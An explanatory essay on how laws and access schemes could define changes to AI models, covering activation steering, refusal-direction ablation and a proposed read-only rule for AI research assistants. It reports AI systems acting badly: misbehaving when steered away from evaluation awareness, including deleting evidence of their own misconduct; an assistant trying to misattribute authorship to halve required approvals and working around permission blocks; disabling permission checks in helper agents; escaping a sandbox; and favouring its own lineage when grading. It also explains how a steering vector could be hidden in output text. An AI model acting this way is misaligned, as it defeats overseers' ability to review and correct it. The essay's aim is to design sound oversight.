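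The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office describes a U.S. bill that would have a federal agency monitor the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life. If a small steering vector brought out a dangerous ability that a model did not normally show, the agency would have to decide whether the unsteered model counted as having it.

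The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands. A hook that ablates the responsible direction suppresses the behaviour only for people who run the hook. Writing the ablation into the weights would come closer to removal, but further training can restore a behaviour without reversing the edit, as Glass and colleagues found with refusals. The agency would need to decide how lasting a removal has to be.

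### The European Union's one-third threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a model, usually the company that developed it. Someone who modifies another company's model can acquire provider duties too. For general-purpose models, European Commission guidelines base this on the computing used for the modification, with a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model, according to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026).

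DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. One third of that is 10²⁴, ten times the limit on further training in the MIRI draft. At the rate calculated above, the most compute-intensive steering vectors from Meral and colleagues would take less than 1/16,000 of it. Patching and averaging use even less computing.

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg object that the threshold can miss activation steering and knowledge editing, which may change a model's behaviour substantially while using almost no computing. The refusal experiments support this objection, since Glass and colleagues' edits stopped five models from refusing most harmful requests, and such edits take little more than some forward passes and matrix arithmetic. By contrast, training a model to write in another language could use a great deal of computing without making the model more dangerous.

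The threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computing from the number of chips and how long they ran, and a high threshold spares thousands of small users from legal duties meant for large developers. It is less suited to a read-only rule, which is meant to catch changes that people might otherwise miss. Exempting small computations would exempt most interpretability work, including the permanent removal of a safety behaviour.

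For high-risk AI systems, such as those that schools use to make important decisions about students, the Act also applies the concept of a "substantial modification", which can lead to a new assessment of the system. Afdideh and colleagues note that the Act does not define fine-tuning or distinguish it technically from other modifications. Whether a steered model has undergone a substantial modification would depend on its effects and intended use, as well as on which numbers changed.

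### Choosing a technique to stay outside a rule

Any definition based on a technique gives people a reason to choose a different technique. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study this problem in the AI Act. They use the term "avoision" for behaviour between legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and include only behaviour that complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and benefits the company. They sort it by whether a company avoids the law's scope, claims an exemption or moves itself into a less regulated category.

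One of their historical examples closely resembles steering. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. A developer under a ban on weight changes could train a steering vector and attach it with a hook, without writing to the weights. Customers would get much the same behaviour as if the developer had added a new bias.

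A hook can serve legitimate research purposes better than a weight edit, because researchers need to turn an ablation on and off, restrict it to one position, or try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. Using a hook is therefore weak evidence that someone is trying to avoid a rule, though attaching the same vector to a product for months is stronger evidence.

The AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues warn that companies could present commercial work as research, and that datasets and models made for research could end up in products. They note that some companies already use research-only data commercially, a practice known as data laundering. Similarly, answers saved from a steered model in an exempt interpretability study could end up in a training set.

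The paper also describes a "human veneer", where a person makes the final decision so that the company can argue that its AI system is not autonomous. People often rely too heavily on AI advice, so the extra step may not reduce harm. Both the British draft, which relies on human approval, and a read-only rule that lets an assistant calculate a new matrix for a person to install run this risk. Approval only helps if the person tests the edited model and can refuse to install it.

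Yew and colleagues propose these tactics as ways companies might respond, and the AI Act is too recent for much evidence of them in practice. Even so, the financial incentive is substantial. They cite an estimate that bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000, and fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company would therefore find an unregulated hook cheaper than a regulated weight edit with the same effect.

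### How long a change lasts

Afdideh and colleagues use several criteria, rather than a single test, to describe changes to trained models. They reviewed 48 adaptation techniques and described each by its mechanism, goal, data needs, persistence, scope and the type of model it suits. The categories are meant to help with technical records and governance, and a technique's inclusion does not imply that using it triggers a legal duty.

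One classification of methods by mechanism describes activation steering as changing intermediate activations "without weight modification". It puts fine-tuning and adapters such as LoRA in a category for training that updates parameters, and editing a fact with a formula in another for methods that change parameters by arithmetic. This separation is useful for applying the treaty definition, which makes optimisation essential to a training run and therefore does not clearly cover edits such as directional ablation.

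Persistence describes how long a change lasts and how the model keeps it between sessions. The categories range from a prompt that affects one session to permanent retraining, and include changes that build up over time. A technique's persistence can vary. Afdideh and colleagues note that a prompt can apply to a single request or be part of a product's maintained configuration.

A steering vector can likewise serve a single experiment or stay in a product's start-up files for years. A ROME edit changes the parameters, but it lasts only seconds if a program reverses it after one test. A rule based only on mechanism would permit the long-lasting vector and forbid the brief edit. A rule based only on persistence would permit the brief edit, but enforcing it would require investigating how people later used the vector.

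Patching normally doesn't persist, since each run needs its own saved activations. Ablation can range from a hook on one forward pass to a new weight file. Afdideh and colleagues list persistent changes made at inference time among the field's open challenges, which is consistent with the legal texts' awkward handling of saved vectors.

They connect persistence to model consistency, which means preserving a model's behaviour across versions and uses, or changing it only in a controlled way. A model can score the same on a benchmark after a change and still behave differently in unusual cases that matter to its users. In the fine-tuned models that Tang and colleagues attacked, for example, general-knowledge scores hardly moved while resistance to attacks changed greatly. An inspector could use records of persistence to decide when to repeat the safety tests, but not to replace them.

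Regulators can also agree in advance which changes a developer may make. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts plans that specify future modifications to a medical device's AI model. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition would similarly approve a set of small modifications before a large training run began. An interpretability project could work the same way. One approval could cover any steering vector below a stated strength in a test copy of the model, and anything that left the project would need a new request. This depends on good records, but according to Afdideh and colleagues, audits have found that submissions to the FDA persistently omit technical details that reviewers need.

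### Older definitions of weights and derivatives

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a model weight as a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine its outputs. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report who held the weights and how they protected them.

A steering vector is a set of numbers that help determine a model's outputs, so the only doubtful words in the order's definition of model weights are "parameter" and "within". Once someone writes the vector into a bias, both words clearly apply. Until then, the answer depends on whether the hook that adds it is part of the model, which the order left open. Activations also help determine outputs, but they are not parameters in the ordinary sense, so patching would not create new model weights. The distinction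 mattered little for the order's purpose, because a stolen vector is almost useless without the model.

The Open RAIL-M licence, which accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, defines "derivatives of the model" to include modifications, works based on the model, and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from the original's weights, parameters, activations or outputs. The definition explicitly covers distillation, including when it uses the original's internal representations or text it generated. People who distribute a derivative must pass on the licence's restrictions on harmful uses.

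This wording covers some routes to lasting change better than the newer texts' definitions do. If an assistant steers a model and someone trains a student model on its answers, the student is a derivative, even though nobody copied or edited the original's weights. A model with the refusal direction removed from its weight matrices is a modification. The status of a steering vector distributed on its own is less clear. It is not another model, but it could count as a work based on the original.

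Borrowing this definition for a read-only rule would leave the status of patching unclear. Moving activations between two runs of the same model transfers patterns of activations but does not create another model, so this part of the definition would not apply, though a broad reading of "modifications" might still include it. The licence can leave this unclear because its restrictions mainly concern how people use and distribute models, but a read-only rule has to specify what an assistant may do during an experiment.

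### What access schemes let researchers do

Schemes for giving outsiders access to models have had to separate activations from weights for practical reasons. In a 2023 report on the access that researchers need, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager listed modifying activations separately from modifying parameters. A researcher running a patching experiment needs permission only to modify activations. A laboratory could therefore allow steering, ablation and patching but not fine-tuning, which is close to what a read-only rule for assistants would do.

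A hook can reproduce the effect of many weight changes, including a LoRA adapter, so permission to use hooks is not fully separate from permission to modify parameters. If the interface also supplied gradients, a researcher could train the adapter without permission to modify parameters. To prevent this, a scheme would have to list gradient access as another permission or limit which calculations a hook may perform.

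The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, hosts large open-weight models that most universities could not afford to run. Researchers write experiments on their own computers with the NNsight library and send them to the server, which carries out the interventions during the forward pass. Many users can share one loaded copy of a model.

When users share one copy of a model, the operator has a strong reason to keep the weights fixed. If one user wrote an ablation into a matrix in memory, everyone else's results would change until somebody restored it. With hooks, the server can steer the model for one request, ablate a head for another and run a third without changes, all with the same weights, so nobody has to reload the original between experiments.

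ControlAI's draft law would also let a British inspector require a company to open up an AI system's "interfaces, tools and technical functionality" and let the inspector operate and test it. The draft does not mention activations or weights. If a company already had an internal tool for attaching hooks, an inspector could reasonably demand to use it, for example to suppress a model's awareness of a test. It is less clear whether the inspector could require the company to build such a tool or to fine-tune the model. The draft would also let the inspector stop the company from watching or recording the evaluation. This would protect the test from developers who might train against it, but the company would not have its own log of the vectors and hooks the inspector used.

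The MIRI draft goes further on access and is stricter about copying. For a monitored training run, the developer would have to provide saved versions of the model on request, including the final one. The coalition's technical staff could then intervene on activations or edit weights without affecting the developer's copy. Inspectors at the training site, however, could not take away data or storage devices. The draft's rules for these inspectors protect against theft more than modification, which makes sense for visitors from a rival country. An AI assistant working inside the company that owns the model poses both risks, so an access scheme for assistants would have to control both the copies they make and the weights they can overwrite.

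## Five tests for a read-only rule, applied to the same experiments

An access scheme that controls copying as well as overwriting still needs a definition of changing a model. Five definitions seem workable, and an inspector could use each as a test. Under each test, a change has occurred if:

- File test: the stored weight file differs from the original.
- Parameter test: any parameter differs, even if only in memory.
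- Equivalence test: a single weight edit could reproduce the effect on every input.
- Persistence test: anything that alters the model's behaviour outlasts the session.
- Ability test: the model becomes better at something, whatever the method.

The table applies the five tests to ten cases. The entries hold if steering adds the same vector at every position, ablation removes one direction after every addition to the residual stream, and the model's architecture allows the equivalent weight edits. "Elsewhere" means the model the assistant received stays the same but another model changes.

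| Case | File | Parameter | Equivalence | Persistence | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering with a hook | No | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Steering file reloaded at every start | No | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Directional ablation with a hook | No | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| The same ablation, written in memory and discarded | No | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Patching from a partner sentence | No | No | No | No | Unlikely |
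| Saved adapter on frozen weights | No | If added parameters count | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Prompt for one conversation | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Saved conversion to lower precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| Training another model on steered answers | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Possibly elsewhere |
| Copy edited on another computer | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Possibly elsewhere |

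The answers in the last column depend on the details of the experiment. For example, a steering vector trained by reinforcement learning can make a model much better at maths, but one that makes it talk about weddings does not.

### Where the tests disagree

Only the parameter test distinguishes an ablation written into memory from a hook with the same effect. This distinction is useful on a shared server but achieves little when a researcher works on a private copy and reloads it afterwards.

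Only the persistence test distinguishes a steering vector used for one afternoon from the same vector loaded every time the model starts. The difference matters because a product that always loads the vector is in practice running a different model than it would without the vector.

The file and parameter tests can also treat a trivial change more severely than a serious one. Under both tests, converting a model to two-byte weights counts as a modification, but using a hook to remove the refusal direction does not.

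Anthropic has used several of the methods in the table for the same purpose. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that limited the model's help with building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the safeguard could modify the prompt, add steering vectors or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (the family that includes LoRA), all without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* reports that Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after strong criticism. The system now visibly passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

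A fixed weight edit acts on every request, but the original safeguard acted only on certain ones, so the equivalence test might not have counted the vectors, the fine-tuning or the modified prompts as modifications. If the safeguard had acted on every request, the test would have counted the vectors and the fine-tuning but not the modified prompts. The persistence test would have counted all three, because the safeguard stayed in place from one conversation to the next. The ability test would have counted none of them, because they made the model less useful.

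Two products can also differ greatly while using the same model. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a small number of partners with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because separate classifiers detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8. Switching off the classifiers would give users a much stronger hacking tool without changing any weights or activations. Whether this counts under the ability test depends on whether "the model" includes the software that controls which requests reach it.

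### The case for and against each test

The file test is the easiest to enforce because an inspector only has to compare two hashes, without understanding the experiment or judging anyone's intentions. People copy, release and load the file, so keeping it fixed also preserves part of the link between a model and its safety results. But the test is open to avoision. In another of Yew and colleagues' historical examples, Chrysler imported a small vehicle in 2001 as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under easier environmental rules. A developer could similarly keep an unchanged weight file for inspectors and add the steering vectors afterwards.

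Unlike the file test, the parameter test covers edits to weights after they are loaded. An operator can enforce it by giving the assistant no way to write to the memory that holds the weights. This would mostly hinder harmless work, such as precision conversion and brief factual edits. An assistant could often use a hook to get the same result as a weight edit, so the rule would slow research down without preventing much.

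The best argument for the equivalence test is that it treats a hook and the matching bias edit alike. However, it doesn't treat all hooks alike, because it counts steering as a modification but not patching. It is also easy to evade, since a hook that skips only the first position no longer matches the usual bias edit, even though the model's answers may be almost the same.

Counting approximate equivalents would deal with that trick, but it would bring back the problem with prompts, since Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a prompt with a fixed weight change. The test's result also depends on the model's design, so an inspector would have to do the mathematics separately for each experiment.

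The persistence test is closer to the purpose of a read-only rule, which is partly to stop lasting changes from going unnoticed. It would allow nearly all interpretability experiments and still cover saved vectors, start-up code and the notes an agent leaves for its next session. Afdideh and colleagues suggest that the controls may need to vary with the degree of persistence, including version records for permanent changes, monitoring for changes that build up and rollbacks for temporary ones.

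It is hard to decide when a session ends. A forward pass takes a fraction of a second, a conversation may take an hour, and a server program can run for months. A developer could describe an agent's entire project as one session. Exemptions for limited purposes have been stretched like this before. Yew and colleagues cite an account of Japan killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. A rule could prevent this by ending every session when a stated task finishes or after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, whichever comes first.

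The ability test most directly addresses the fear behind the proposed bans. It covers trained vectors, better prompts and new tools for an agent. But nobody can apply it until someone has changed the model and measured the result, and by then the assistant has both the improved model and the method for making it.

The measurements are also becoming less informative. Anthropic used to rely on automated research tasks to show that its models could not greatly speed up AI development. Mythos 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them, so the tasks no longer support that conclusion. The exception was writing a compiler, where it passed 85.3% of the complex tests against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic also found that all past results on another task, speeding up the training of a small language model, depended partly on which processor ran the evaluation. That variation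 could easily hide a modest gain from steering.

An ability test alone would also let an assistant make harmful changes that leave ability the same, such as planting a backdoor or making a model less honest.

### The cost of banning steering against evaluation awareness

Safety evaluations are less useful if a model behaves better because it has recognised them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it had an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour lowered cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for Claude Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single unusual task, but they suggest that an evaluator could badly underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when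 it does not suspect an evaluation.

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being evaluated is inconclusive because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself may prompt the suspicion. Steering avoids this problem, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Barez and colleagues described.

In this experiment, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers made 14 vectors that they thought might represent awareness of being evaluated. They obtained four by subtracting activations for pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which had found patterns for concepts such as fake or suspicious content and living in a simulation. They then steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every position in the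 text, while it responded to 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it might be in an evaluation, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 vectors made such remarks much less common. The misbehaviour rate rose to 8–9% with the most effective vectors and was between 0% and 5% with most of the others. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct, but with steering it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

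The researchers also tried ten random autoencoder patterns, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones. These reduced the remarks about evaluations by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical vector. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning as well as weakening its suspicion, and Anthropic acknowledges this possibility for the deleted files.

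Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it was aware of evaluations, but that training had also improved it in other ways. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios.

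Anthropic has repeated this kind of experiment on later models. For Mythos 5, it tested three vectors for evaluation awareness on 200 scenarios. It also used five control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One vector, based on descriptions of agents that behave differently when someone is watching, clearly reduced remarks about evaluations and increased misbehaviour. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Some control vectors had a comparable effect on misbehaviour, so part of the increase may come from steering in general. When steering had its largest effects, the model often wrote in its reasoning that there was a problem and then went ahead anyway.

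A rule that banned any change to activations would certainly prevent an AI assistant from doing this research, and the equivalence test could too. This would affect work that assistants already do. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude helped an interpretability researcher investigate a new steering direction. Claude read the existing code, wrote tools to build the vectors, ran the experiment and reported graded results.

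Under a strict rule, an assistant could still read activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that read a model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which describes them in words. The investigator looked for differences between those descriptions and what the model wrote. In some cases the model seemed to recognise an evaluation without mentioning it and behaved well, and in others it seemed to recognise one and failed it anyway. All five tests would permit this work, because the investigator changed nothing in the model it studied.

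Reading can show that a model suspects an evaluation, but it gives much weaker evidence of how that suspicion affects its behaviour. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judge found that internal signs of awareness were connected to a choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

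Anthropic also compared three measures of awareness for Mythos 5: activation probes, descriptions from the autoencoder and the model's own ratings of how likely a transcript was to come from an evaluation. Each could distinguish audits from real use, but the correlations between them were small. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, researchers tried to predict misbehaviour from activations alone, using 1,000 answers from the earlier version of the model, and did only slightly better than chance.

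Prompting can replace some of the steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions (which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking) from the system prompt eliminated evaluation awareness in open-weight models, even capable ones. But Anthropic also found more signs of awareness in inherently implausible scenarios, and a prompt insisting that a strange scenario is real could easily make it seem less real.

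Requiring a person to approve every intervention would have a less obvious drawback. The main Sonnet 4.5 experiment used 14 chosen vectors and ten random ones on 100 scenarios, which makes 2,400 steered answers for one version of the model. If each vector needed separate approval, researchers would be tempted to leave out the random ones, which provided much of the evidence that the main result was meaningful. Approving a whole set of experiments at once would avoid this.

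### Free interventions inside a session, with control over what leaves

A combined rule could let an assistant freely steer, ablate, patch and even edit weights in memory during a session. When the session ends, the system would stop the program, delete its working files, reload the weights from a file with a verified hash and restore the software around the model. Results would leave only through a channel that a person or a trusted program checks.

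A reset alone is not enough, because a model can use a new ability before the reset removes it. A model steered to be better at research could design a more efficient training method in an hour, and the design would remain after the reset if it were included in the final report. The altered model should therefore answer only the experiment's prompts and have no tools that act outside the session.

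Most of the cases in the table fit this rule easily. Prompts, patches, hooks, temporary memory edits and precision conversions can take place inside a session. A steering file or adapter could leave the session only with approval, and steered answers would carry a label. Limits on network traffic would prevent the assistant from copying the model to another computer.

The assistant must not control the reset or the checks. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude was helping to merge a change into a shared codebase. The change needed two approvals because an AI agent had written it. Claude had earlier saved a note telling itself to list the human user as the author, which would reduce the requirement to one approval. It started to follow the note, but a permission check blocked it. In nine of 886 sampled uses, reviewers found that Claude had worked around a block instead of stopping.

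A saved note like that is a lasting change, even though it is only a few words long. It affected the assistant's behavior in a later session and could have weakened human review. The combined rule would have to count notes as material that leaves the session, and reviewers would need system records rather than the assistant's own labels to establish who made each file.

Later models still need outside enforcement. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 tried to get around safeguards, for example by starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

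Small vectors are hard to contain. An assistant could shrink an 8-kilobyte vector further by keeping only the sign of each of its 4,096 numbers. That takes 4,096 bits, or about 683 characters if each character carries six bits. If the original numbers follow a bell curve, the similarity (cosine) between the original vector v and the vector of its signs is:

cosine = average of |v| / √(average of v²) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

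The shortened vector would therefore point in roughly the same direction as the original, and a paragraph of random-looking letters would be long enough to carry it. Real activations often contain a few unusually large numbers, which would make the match worse, but the assistant could send those separately. A reviewer could reject unexplained strings of letters, but would find it much harder to notice a vector spread over the last digits of a long table of results.

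An averaged vector doesn't need to leave, because people can rebuild it from its recipe. Anthropic printed the sentence pairs behind its four Sonnet 4.5 vectors, so anyone who can record activations in an open-weight model can make similar vectors for that model. Outsiders cannot use such vectors on Claude, because Anthropic does not let them change its activations.

Controlling which vectors a program can load is therefore more reliable than controlling which vectors leave a session. A developer's products could accept only approved start-up files and hooks, so a vector smuggled out of a session would have no effect on them. This would not protect an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it controls the software that runs it.

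Published findings are even harder to contain, and containing them would usually defeat the purpose of allowing the research. The finding that steering can make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave helps evaluators design more realistic scenarios, but it could also help someone make another model less cautious. The finding that a few small vectors recover most of the benefit of reinforcement learning is useful both for understanding models and for improving them with little compute. People can learn either fact even if no files leave.

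A reviewer could delay a report that explained how to make a model much more capable, as other fields do with some sensitive research. But reviewers often couldn't predict which findings other people could use to build better models. The combined rule can make lasting changes visible and keep an altered model from replacing the original unnoticed. It cannot stop an assistant's discoveries from speeding up AI development, and a treaty meant to do that would also have to restrict research topics.

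### Which model the assistant changes

The risks of a hook depend on whether the assistant attaches it to itself, a copy of itself, its successor or a small research model. Anthropic did not name the model that Claude steered in the session with the interpretability researcher, but applying a read-only rule would require knowing which model it was.

An assistant takes the greatest risk when it intervenes on itself. If it attaches a hook to the model it is running on, it changes the judgement it uses to run the experiment. For example, if it suppresses its own awareness of being evaluated, it might lose some of the caution that would otherwise make it stop, since Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often under this kind of steering. It could also misreport the results without noticing. A rule could prevent this by requiring the assistant and the model under study to run as separate programs and giving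 the assistant no access to its own activations.

Intervening on a separate copy of the assistant's model avoids that problem, because the assistant's own judgement stays the same. But the copy has identical weights, so any vector that works in one will work in the other. Experiments on subliminal learning showed that traits can also pass through training data more easily between identical models. An intervention on a copy is safe only if the system controls both what leaves the session and what the assistant can load later.

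Work on a successor needs the closest control of outputs, because developers often study a model before they finish training it. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations used an early version, as did some of the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5. If steered answers from an early version entered the training data, the released model could inherit their effects, so labeling those answers matters most in this work.

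The assistant should also not be the only judge of its successor. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 score transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling it either that a Claude model had produced them or that another company's model had. It scored the same transcripts about 0.1 points more favourably, on a ten-point scale, when told that Claude was responsible. The bias is small, but an assistant that approves changes to the next Claude model would face this kind of comparison many times. A person, or a model from another developer, could check a sample of its decisions.

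Small research models need much less protection. GPT-2 small cannot do useful AI research, with or without steering, so there is little direct danger in an assistant permanently editing a copy. A rule could let assistants write to the weights of such models, so that researchers don't have to simulate every edit with hooks. The findings could still help developers of larger models, but so could findings from research that people do by hand.

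An exemption for small models would need a limit on ability as well as size. Models with only a few billion weights can now gain a lot from steering or a small adapter, and training methods keep improving. Vectors can also transfer between related models, as they did between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The exemption should exclude small relatives of the assistant's own model, because an assistant could find a vector in one and later try it on a larger model.
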